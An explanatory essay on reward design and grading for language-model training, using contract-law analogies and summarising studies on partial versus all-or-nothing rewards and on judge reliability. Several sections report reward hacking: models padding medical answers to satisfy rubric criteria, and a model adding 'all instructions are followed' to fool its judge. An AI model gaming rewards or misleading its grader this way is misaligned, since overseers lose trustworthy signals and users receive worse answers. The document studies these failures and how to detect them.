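Dividing by the standard deviation also discards much of the information in the size of the deductions. If half the notices in a group were like A and half like D, their gated scores of 0.90 and 0.85 would become advantages of +1 and −1, just as scores of 1 and 0 would. A court needs to know whether a defect costs £55 or £174, but when a group contains only two kinds of output, this method uses only the order of their scores.

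### Meta's comparison of three rewards

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model to follow instructions. A judge model checked each output against a rubric. The all-or-nothing reward was given only if the output met every criterion, the fractional reward was the share of criteria it met, and the hybrid reward was the average of the two.

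They tested the results on a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with rubrics written by experts. It covers complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in a system prompt, which is where an operator sets rules for the model. The scores are percentages of conversations in which the model met every criterion:

| Training | Single requests | Earlier instructions | System prompts | Reported average |
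|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid reward | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional reward | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The hybrid reward's reported average of 55.7 looks like an error, because its three scores average 52.8 and 55.7 is also its score on single requests. With the corrected average, the hybrid ranks last. All-or-nothing reward has the best average either way.

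The benchmark favours that reward because it also counts an output as a success only if every criterion is met. A model could raise the share of criteria it meets from 70 to 90 per cent without fully satisfying any more requests, and the benchmark would show no gain. He and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred reward matches the way they test.

The match can't explain every result, though. By the same strict measure, fractional reward was 8 points better on instructions from earlier in the conversation, but on single requests it left the model worse than before training. He and colleagues suggest that fractional reward may also pass on more of the judge's mistakes about individual criteria. But all-or-nothing reward is sensitive to those mistakes too, because one wrongly failed criterion turns a 1 into a 0. They call the comparison preliminary, and it covers only one model.

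### How a mediocre output can stall learning

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why partial credit can go wrong. In the paper's simplified setting, training pushes the model towards an output with a strength equal to that output's current probability multiplied by the gap between its reward and the average reward. A mediocre output that the model already writes often can therefore get a stronger push than an excellent one it rarely writes.

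They illustrate this with five possible outputs. The best has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the other three have −1. In one version, the model initially writes the mediocre output 50 per cent of the time and the best one 5 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 × 1 = 0. The push towards the best output is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the push towards the mediocre one is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as strong. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the best output becomes rarer as the mediocre one becomes more common. Once the model writes the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and learning nearly stops.

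If the developer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the average reward starts at −0.9. The push towards the best output is then 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and every other output gets a negative push, so the model moves directly towards the best output.

They prove that, for any length of time, training on the accurate rewards takes at least that much longer to get close to the best result if the best output starts out rare enough. The proof assumes a single request, a model much simpler than a real language model, and exact calculation of each step.

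A court would consider an award of −1 unjust for work worth 0.8. In training, that reward is unjust to nobody, and the model reaches the best output sooner. This is the clearest case for separating compensation from incentive.

The main theorem also assumes that the outputs have no features in common. If the best and mediocre outputs are similar, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, so the mediocre output need not get in the way. If their features conflict, the model may never reach the best output. Output A's 208 words are almost the same text as a 200-word notice, so giving it partial credit probably does little harm. An English notice that meets every other term has much less in common with the required Spanish one, and a model that usually writes in English could get stuck producing English notices for a reward of 7/8.

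Some scoring mistakes barely matter in training. Shang and colleagues show that an output whose reward is below the model's starting average generally doesn't become more likely, so its exact score is unimportant unless the output is actually one of the best and was scored too low. Mistakes in scoring outputs the model almost never writes also have little effect. A developer can therefore spend less time than an evaluator deciding whether a very poor notice deserves 0.1 or 0.3.

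### Training on pairs of instructions

To test the idea on a real language model, Shang and colleagues took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same pair of instructions to each. The instructions came from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using 96 outputs per prompt. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the output followed, while the binary reward gave credit only if the output followed both.

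When the model was already much better at one instruction than the other, partial reward could leave it following only the easier one, while binary reward could teach it to follow both. When the model started out about equally good at both instructions, either reward usually worked well. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results.

However, the binary reward was unreliable. In the setting where it outperformed partial reward, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With a binary reward, the model can learn from fully correct outputs only if it first produces them by chance often enough. The outcome varied even when the researchers fixed the random seed, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable.

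For other pairs, partial reward quickly taught both instructions, even though one was initially far easier. Binary reward taught neither instruction in some of these pairs, often because the model almost never followed both at the start. The researchers tried several pairs for each model and reported those they considered representative, so the results don't show how common each pattern is.

A gap between the success rates is therefore a reason for caution about partial reward, but it does not rule it out. The developer should also check how often the model already meets every requirement in a single output, because binary reward depends on those outputs.

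### Why hard requests need partial credit

If 1 per cent of a model's outputs meet every term, about 92 per cent of groups of eight will contain no fully compliant output. Under all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from those groups. With 96 outputs per group, the share of such groups falls to 38 per cent, but the model has to write twelve times as much text.

*MDP-GRPO* (2026) measured how compliance falls as prompts include more constraints. Before training, its model met every constraint on fewer than 10 per cent of prompts with four constraints. On prompts with five, full compliance was about 12 per cent after training with ordinary GRPO and roughly 20 per cent with a version designed to keep some learning signal when fully compliant outputs are rare. Most of the improvement was on constraints such as format, punctuation and length, with less on constraints that required knowledge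 of a language. Rewards can help a model use Spanish it has already learned, but they are a slow way to teach it the language.

The strongest evidence for partial credit comes from Wen and colleagues, whose graded reward also gives credit for near misses. They trained two Qwen3 models on the same data with different rewards, using eight outputs per request. This table gives the percentage of their test requests on which each model met every constraint:

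| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Satisfaction rate | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| Graded credit, simple average | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| Graded credit, near misses limited | 15.3 | 19.6 |

The model trained with all-or-nothing reward scored lowest of the trained models on an all-or-nothing test, so matching the reward to the test evidently does not guarantee the best result.

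The last row uses Wen and colleagues' rule that the combined credit for near misses can't outweigh the credit for one fully met constraint. When they removed the rule and averaged the credits, Qwen3-8B did worse on this test than it did with the satisfaction rate.

They also tracked how often two outputs in a group had identical rewards. This happened much less often with the satisfaction rate than with all-or-nothing reward, and least often with the graded reward. The graded reward also had a bigger advantage for the smaller model, as one would expect if a lack of fully correct outputs was holding that model back.

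### Rewarding the words responsible

*Rubrics to Tokens* reports results that partly conflict with these. It compared all-or-nothing reward with the satisfaction rate on three models, and all-or-nothing reward often did better. On MulDimIF, a benchmark of requests with several constraints, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct scored 66.83 per cent after training on the all-or-nothing reward and 56.92 per cent after training on the satisfaction rate. Training that model on the satisfaction rate became unstable, and its accuracy fell sharply partway through.

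Differences in how well the models performed before training may explain part of the disagreement. The models in *Rubrics to Tokens* started at between 35 and 56 per cent on MulDimIF, while Wen and colleagues' models met every constraint on only 5 to 7 per cent of that team's own test requests. Llama 4 Maverick, which also did best on average with all-or-nothing reward, started at 51.4 per cent on Meta's benchmark. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but all-or-nothing reward seems to work better when the model already succeeds fairly often.

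Ordinary GRPO gives every word in an output the same advantage. In Output C, this punishes the correct address along with the patient's name. *Rubrics to Tokens* tries to direct the reward to the words responsible. A separate model estimates how relevant each token (a word or part of a word) is to each constraint. Relevant tokens get a positive score if the output meets the constraint and a negative score if it doesn't. The method then standardises these scores within the output, averages them over the constraints and adds them, at half weight, to the usual advantage.

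When an output broke the instruction "Do not include word 'ride' in your response", the relevance model picked out that word and its neighbours. On average, the method beat the strongest ordinary reward by 2.50 percentage points on tests of full compliance and by 1.64 points on the satisfaction rate. It used 8.5 per cent more computing time.

Identifying the right words matters. When the researchers replaced the relevance estimates with random numbers, one model scored 70.43 per cent on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, compared with 82.99 per cent when every token had the same weight. The method is also less suited to omissions, such as a missing phone number, than to content that appears in the text, such as a patient's name, because an omission has no words to identify.

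For tasks with many steps, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives partial credit for reaching intermediate points in a reference solution. An output that reaches the right answer by another route gets credit for all of the points, so it can't score less than a failed attempt that reached more of them. This reward therefore has the same best behaviour as a reward for the final answer alone. That is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning. The accurate rewards in the five-output illustration also put the best output first.

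### When higher rewards bring worse answers

All these rewards depend on a rubric, and a model can learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the job. *LIFT* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that checked only whether a response met the constraints on its wording and form, not whether it answered the question. The reward was 1 if the response met all the constraints and 1/256 otherwise. The median response length fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38 per cent of the responses had fewer than 30 words and a score of at least 0.8.

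This reward was almost all-or-nothing, so being strict about the listed terms did not help with the missing one. A human builder would assume the client wants a house as well as the right brand of pipe, but the developer has to put that kind of assumption into the reward.

Models can also learn to mislead the judge. In early training runs, He and colleagues found that their model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which led the judge to give high rewards. They trained the judge on human assessments and added two criteria to every rubric. One required a response without odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other required a complete ending. They report that these criteria dealt with the problem.

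A weighted sum creates a different incentive. If meeting each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, the model can raise its reward most easily by meeting the easy criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using such a sum as the reward. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

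The researchers then compared the weighted sum with ProRubric, their method of paying only for complete groups of criteria, with two to five groups per rubric. They measured *coverage*, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
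| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, without rewording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

ProRubric did better than the weighted sum on both measures, but limiting the length of the answers did not. With answers 42 per cent shorter, the weighted sum still reached only 27.1 on appropriateness. The rule that every criterion in a group must hold was probably not essential, because partial credit for each group worked about as well. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score also worked about as well, and this resembles how a court weighs all the circumstances together. None of these alternatives gives separate credit for each small criterion.

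Putting all the terms into a single group matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage. In about two thirds of the groups of outputs, every output received the same reward, so the model had less to learn from. Sorting related terms into a few groups seems to be a reasonable compromise between rewarding each term separately and using one all-or-nothing test.

All the trained models in the table still scored far lower on appropriateness than the untrained one. ProRubric still added up rewards across its groups, so it continued to favor longer answers, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The effect on appropriateness also depended on the kind of task. In creative and other writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers could not establish why.

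### Paying for what an answer leaves out

Giving more weight to criteria about what an answer should avoid largely failed to fix padding when *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a comparison for its own method.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with an ordinary weighted sum as the reward raised coverage from 22.6 to 35.7 per cent but made the answers 3.8 times as long. In blind comparisons, GPT-5.4 chose them over the untrained model's answers only 3.1 per cent of the time. Putting more weight on what to avoid raised this win rate to 8.5 per cent, though the answers were still nearly as long. On a second medical benchmark, the same change lowered the win rate from 7.1 to 6.3 per cent.

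This is probably because such criteria name particular mistakes, and there are too many ways to pad an answer to list them all. They also make up less than a tenth of the criteria in the dataset. As with an incomplete contract, giving more weight to the existing terms doesn't cover the missing ones.

FORK, the method that worked, splits the whole answer into units of about a sentence each and checks whether each unit is factually correct and necessary. To judge necessity, it divides one point per criterion equally among the units that address that criterion. If five sentences repeat the clinic's opening date, each gets a fifth of a point for it. Units with too few points count as unnecessary. *Precision* is the share of units that pass both tests.

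The simplest version of the reward combines precision *P* with coverage *R* as follows:

reward = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

This is the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, which stays low if either is low. An answer with 90 per cent coverage and 10 per cent precision gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.50. When Ryu and colleagues used an ordinary average in training, coverage fell from 32.5 to 26.2 per cent, because gains in precision could make up for missing content.

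When the harmonic mean was the reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers 68.0 per cent of the time. These answers were about 1.5 times as long as the untrained model's. Precision rose from 46.6 to 53.2 per cent, but coverage was 3.2 points lower than with the weighted sum. A version that gave coverage slightly more weight recovered that loss, with 35.8 per cent coverage and 49.0 per cent precision.

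For the clinic, FORK would discourage a model from adding paragraphs about the history of Mill Road. It would not replace the gates, because a sentence that names a patient may be true and may even help meet the term about a friendly tone.

Any of these designs can fail if the judge makes a mistake. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a judge that credited a response for asking where the patient lived, when the response had only mentioned regional differences in medical guidelines. One such mistake can turn a negative advantage into a positive one. If the clinic's judge missed Output B's wrong date, the output's weighted score would rise from 0.75 to 1. Its advantage in the group of four would change from −1.61 to +1.63, and training would encourage wrong dates.

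### Choosing a reward

A developer can choose a reward by checking what the model does before training. The procedure below is a proposal based on these experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Identify the conditions.** Decide which terms must never fail, such as the ban on naming patients, and make sure that breaking one always scores worse than an honest failure.
2. **Measure the starting rates.** Have the model write perhaps 100 outputs for typical requests. Record how often it meets each term and how often it meets all of them.
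3. **Estimate how many groups will be useful.** If the chance of full compliance is *p* and each group has *G* outputs, the chance that a group contains at least one fully compliant output is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*.
4. **If most groups will contain one, start with all-or-nothing reward.** Repeat the training a few times if possible, because the result can vary between runs.
5. **If few groups will contain one, use partial credit.** Combine related terms into groups, and limit the total credit for near misses.
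6. **If one term is much harder than the rest, follow its success rate separately.** If that rate stays flat or falls while the reward rises, the model may be settling for the easier terms.

If 20 of the clinic's 100 test notices meet all eight terms, about 83 per cent of groups of eight notices will contain at least one perfect notice, so all-or-nothing reward should work, even if the word limit is much harder to meet than the other terms. For a longer request on which only 1 per cent of outputs are perfect, just 8 per cent of groups will contain one, so the developer needs partial credit.

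The difficult case is a request with few perfect outputs and one term that is far harder than the others. The developer can try larger groups, or start with requests that contain fewer terms. Another option is to begin with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing reward once perfect outputs are common enough. None of these experiments tested a switch; Meta's hybrid, which did poorly, mixed the two rewards throughout. If the model never meets the hard term, pass-or-fail credit for that term can't help, and the model needs credit for near misses or examples to copy.

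Conditions need separate treatment because an all-or-nothing reward gives 0 both to a notice that names a patient and to one that is eight words too long. A simple solution is to give −1 for a broken condition, 0 for any other failure and 1 for a perfect notice. In a group with one perfect notice, six ordinary failures and one that names a patient, the advantages are +2, 0 and −2. Even without a perfect notice, the model learns not to name the patient. The same scale ranks a blank page above a notice that names a patient, whereas a gate at zero gives both 0. With partial credit, the developer can keep −1 for broken conditions and score everything else from 0 to 1.

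Even a very large penalty will have little effect if the model rarely breaks the condition. If only one notice in 10,000 names a patient, training will almost never include an example to penalize. The developer should add requests that make the mistake more likely, such as one that asks the model to thank the patient who suggested the new site.

During training, the developer should regularly check some outputs against criteria that are not used in the reward. In the medical experiments, coverage rose while the answers got worse, and only the physicians' separate criteria showed the decline. A sudden change in length is also a warning sign, and it is easier to check. If the clinic's notices shrink to 20 words while the reward keeps rising, somebody should read them before training continues.

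## Choosing and checking the judge

Every score and reward depends on a judge who decides whether an output met each term and how much any failure matters. In American trials, the jury usually decides whether a breach was material, and it doesn't have to explain its verdict. Appeal judges give reasons, which later courts can build on. In 1995, Oppenheimer relied on Cardozo's 1921 opinion about Kent's pipe, so the court had to explain why a late letter was different. An evaluator needs judges who can grade thousands of outputs, and it needs written reasons to keep their decisions consistent.

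### Whose satisfaction counts

Section 228 of the *Restatement* covers disputes over contracts that require the work to satisfy the customer. Courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person in the customer's position would be satisfied, if they can practicably decide that. Otherwise they ask only whether the customer is honestly dissatisfied, even if nobody else would agree.

A federal appeals court had to choose between these standards in *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), which Open Casebook's *Performance and Breach* reprints. Baystone was building an addition to a Chevrolet factory in Indiana and hired Morin to put up the aluminium walls. The contract gave the factory's owner, General Motors, the final say on "artistic effect". General Motors' representative rejected the walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. Baystone had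 another firm replace them and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000. There was evidence that the new walls had the same striped look.

The trial judge told the jury to ask whether General Motors, "as a reasonable person, should have been satisfied", and Morin won. Judge Richard Posner upheld the result by comparing the factory wall with two other purchases. A steel plant's manager can't reject a shipment of pig iron because the pieces aren't pretty, even under a clause that leaves acceptance strictly to the owner. But someone who commissions a portrait wants it to please him, not a jury of connoisseurs, so a court would ask only whether he rejected it in good faith. The wall was closer to the pig iron, because the contract specified unpainted aluminium, which usually has an uneven finish, and the words "artistic effect" came from a general-purpose form.

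Appearance can therefore be a matter of function or taste, depending on what the work is for, and so can tone. The clinic's notice exists to inform patients, so a grader can ask whether a reasonable clinic manager would send Output D, which sounds like a tax demand. If the manager had asked for a poem to read at her sister's wedding, only she could say whether it was good enough. Invoice records and computer code, like the pig iron, should almost always be judged by function.

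One of Posner's reasons for using the reasonable person's standard doesn't apply to AI. He thought Morin would have charged more to accept the risk that General Motors would reject its work on a whim, and that General Motors had little reason to pay for that freedom. A model doesn't charge fussy users extra, so the better reason for using the standard with AI is that an evaluator can apply it without finding the original user and can use it to compare models. When the user is available and the work is a matter of taste, the evaluator should let the user decide.

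Her reasons still matter. If she rejects the poem because the wedding was cancelled, her rejection is no evidence about the poem's quality. Evaluators who collect users' verdicts should ask for a short reason with each one and set aside any verdict whose reason has nothing to do with the output.

### Asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is the nearest working version of the reasonable person's standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A professional had already completed each one, typically in about 11.5 hours and for about $200. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and choose one of three grades:

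1. It falls short of the professional's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three people grade each project independently and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

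Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could satisfy the listed items and still fail professional standards, especially in design. That supports judging the output as a whole, as a court does. However, the scale has no grade for work that a client would accept at a lower price, so a slightly flawed floor plan and an empty file can both get a 1.

The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time on whether the work was acceptable, but they rejected nearly everything. Two people who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would agree 94.2 per cent of the time. In a harder task, evaluators compared the work of two AI agents and could prefer either one or call it a tie. They agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. They preferred opposite agents only 5.9 per cent of the time, so most of the disagreement was about whether a difference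 was big enough to matter. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

The best automation rate was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced 16.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that this figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If the model had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 per cent, with Opus 4.8 second at 8.3 per cent. None of these figures covers models released since July.

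Better models are only part of the explanation, because the newer agents also worked with a critic, a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, up from the original limit of $30 reported in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In contract terms, the benchmark now grades work after a chance to cure defects, although the client never has to ask for the corrections.

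A reasonable client with a clear brief is also easier to satisfy than many real clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses a standard closer to the actual client's. It tested models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and held the models to the standards Epoch expects of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 per cent on the rubric. Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index was about a quarter as high, but the two aren't directly comparable because Epoch's rubric awards partial credit and the Index counts only accepted projects. Epoch's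 staff know what they wanted, but their verdicts may be a poor guide to what another employer would accept.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

Automated tests don't measure satisfaction. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software, runs tests on an AI's proposed code change, or *patch*, and passes it if the tests succeed. In practice, a project's maintainers also have to agree to add the patch to the project, or *merge* it.

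METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the two standards. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches.

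METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68 per cent baseline, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjustment allows for good patches that maintainers rejected by mistake, but not for bad ones they accepted by mistake, so the true gap could be wider.

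Maintainers rated about 85 per cent of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being ready, but would have merged only 68 per cent. They seem to have disagreed mainly over whether a small remaining fault should hold up the patch, which is the question of materiality. Some rejections may also have been due to the unusual conditions, since the problems were old and the projects' usual automatic checks were not running.

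Refusing to merge a patch is also less final than refusing to pay. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and their reasons for requesting changes ranged from untidy code to a failure to fix the original problem. In contract law, a request to tidy the code would be a request for cure. METR notes that the models had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. An evaluator who wants to know how many patches failed materially should count the untidy ones separately from the ones that didn't work.

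An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used an even stricter standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and its code passed the tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged none ready to merge. A patch had to be free of five kinds of fault, including missing documentation and too few tests of its own. This perfect-tender standard may suit a project with hundreds of contributors, where small lapses accumulate.

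It understates the value of work that was partly useful. Four of the 15 patches passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of those four. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. A grader who made deductions for repair time would therefore take off about a third of the benefit instead of all of it. But the estimates are very rough, and one of the four patches had a fault in its main function that the tests missed.

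The choice of standard can greatly change a study's main result. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a discussion of METR's 2026 study, reports that the task length at which the models succeed half the time falls from 50 minutes to 8 when success means a maintainer's approval instead of passing the tests.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

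A compromise is to have maintainers write down what they would look for. For the FrontierCode benchmark, the AI company Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours per task turning their judgment into criteria (Hyrax, 2026). That would be too much work for grading one clinic notice, but it is reasonable for a benchmark that will grade many models.

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its merge rates are out of date. Current models may write much tidier code, but an evaluator still can't tell from tests alone whether they do.

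### How reliable model judges are

Using a model as the judge is cheaper than recruiting maintainers. The best evidence on how accurately models check individual criteria comes from He and colleagues, whose comparison of training rewards also depended on a judge model. Human experts marked whether each response met each criterion and gave a reason. The researchers then compared several judges with the experts using the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive findings that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

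| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After training on experts' verdicts and reasons | 0.656 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, without this training | 0.723 |

The first stage of training used about 5,000 prompts. The second used about 14,000 and rewarded the judge for agreeing with the experts. Training improved the judge a great deal, but it only matched a reasoning model without this training, and both were still well short of perfect.

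This kind of training teaches a judge to recognise a breach but not to assess how serious it is. In one training example, a user wanted each hiking trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. The headers were only bold, so the expert marked the criterion as failed, the same mark a response with no headers would have received.

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that measured judges' agreement on how serious a failure is separately from their agreement on whether it occurred. The delivery company DoorDash comes fairly close in its tests of AI code reviewers, which give a critical fault a weight of 4, a high-severity fault 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. By that measure, its own reviewer found 53.6 per cent of the faults, compared with 30.7 per cent for a simpler system. These scores show how well a reviewer catches the faults DoorDash considers serious, but not whether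 two engineers would give a fault the same weight.

The Center for AI Safety tested a model judge on the whole question of acceptance. The judge opened the AI's work and the professional's work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The centre adjusted the judge's threshold until its acceptance rate matched the human rate for four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones:

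| Model graded | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well (its rank correlation with the human results was 0.90). It was much worse at setting the threshold for acceptable work, so a developer could use it to help choose between two models, but a client could not use it to estimate how often either would meet that threshold.

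The centre blames the judge's limited skill with professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of its 3D model. It used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have seen this, but a judge that can't use the software reliably may look only at the picture. Better AI work may also have subtler faults, and a threshold set on poor work would then be too generous. The centre notes a similar problem with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where the automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

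### Checking a judge before relying on it

An evaluator can measure how much disagreement the vagueness of materiality causes, but can't remove that vagueness. For the clinic's notices, the evaluator might start with a sample of 200, including some from the newest model and plenty of borderline ones. At least two people should label each notice without seeing each other's answers. They should record which terms failed, then separately judge whether a reasonable clinic manager would still accept the notice.

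The evaluator should measure agreement on the second question only for notices that contain a failure. Suppose two people agree that 140 of the 200 notices are faultless and 60 contain a failure. Of those 60, both call 12 material and 32 immaterial, and they split on the other 16, with each calling 8 of them material. They agree on 92 per cent of the whole sample, but on only 73 per cent of the notices that contain a failure.

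Some of that agreement is luck. Each person called a third of the 60 failures material, so they would agree 56 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.733 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If people agree no better than this, the evaluator should find out why before treating a model judge's disagreement with them as an error. Perhaps they made different assumptions about whether the manager would read the notice before it went out.

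The people should then discuss and decide the 16 split cases and keep the decisions in a file. Each entry needs the request, the output, the verdict, the reason and any fact that would have changed the result. The entry for Output A might read: "208 words against a limit of 200. Immaterial, because patients get all the information. Material if the text-message system rejects longer notices." The fact that would change the result makes the entry useful for new cases. Posner's pig iron and portrait work the same way, because a judge can ask which of them a new dispute resembles more.

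A model judge can consult the file of decided cases while grading, but the evaluator should hold back some of the cases to test the judge. Otherwise the judge could score well by copying the answers. Evaluators must also be willing to overrule an old decision and regrade the outputs whose grades relied on it. Connecticut's Supreme Court overruled an old decision in 1982, when it softened its rule on builders' deliberate departures from a contract. METR expects maintainers' standards to change as AI agents write and review more code, so a file about code could go out of date quickly.

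Next, the evaluator should check whether irrelevant changes affect the verdict. The judge could grade the same 50 notices twice, first deciding whether a reasonable manager would send each one and then whether she would refuse to send it. If the answers conflict for six notices, the verdicts on those six depend on how the question is worded. Adding "all instructions are followed" to a notice shouldn't improve its grade, although claims like this fooled an early judge used by He and colleagues. The evaluator should also make changes that ought to affect the verdict, such as moving the opening date by a week, because a judge that gives the same verdict whatever the notice says would pass the first kind of test.

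People should decide the cases that remain in dispute, including those where two judges disagree or where rewording changes the answer. Anyone who knows the work can decide disputes over functional terms, but the user should decide matters of taste. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that both are right. People should therefore also review a random sample of undisputed cases.

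This division of labour can save a lot of time. Each evaluation for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes, so three people grading 240 projects need about 137 hours for each AI agent. The model judge accepted 45 of Opus 4.8's projects, while people accepted 20. If people had graded only those 45, they would have needed about 26 hours and could have removed every mistaken acceptance. They would have missed any good work the judge rejected, so the random sample should include rejections. The evaluator should repeat the check for each new model, because this judge looked accurate until the models improved.

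### Consistency and context

A program that counts words gives Output A the same result every time, but that result doesn't reflect the fact that the clinic's noticeboard has room for 208 words. The manager can take that into account, though she might be stricter on a busy afternoon. Evaluators have to decide which weakness does more harm.

Some inconsistency is tolerable in an average over thousands of outputs, because the mistakes largely cancel out if the judge is too harsh on some notices and equally too lenient on others. A consistent bias remains however many notices the judge grades. For example, the tests in SWE-bench Verified are more repeatable than METR's maintainers, but they pass about twice as many patches as the maintainers would merge. A consistent mistake is worse in training, because the model can learn to exploit it.

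Inconsistency matters more when a single decision, such as whether to send a particular notice to every patient, has serious consequences. A second opinion is worth the delay in those cases.

The balance also depends on the term. Context should rarely excuse a broken condition, so the clinic can have a program compare every name in a notice with its patient list. A person then needs to review only the matches, in case a patient has agreed to appear. This check will miss a patient whom the notice describes without naming, so it needs a narrow term like "do not name any patient". Whether the notice sounds friendly depends on who will read it and why, so the clinic should have a judge who knows its patients decide that, even if the judge's answers sometimes vary from day to day.
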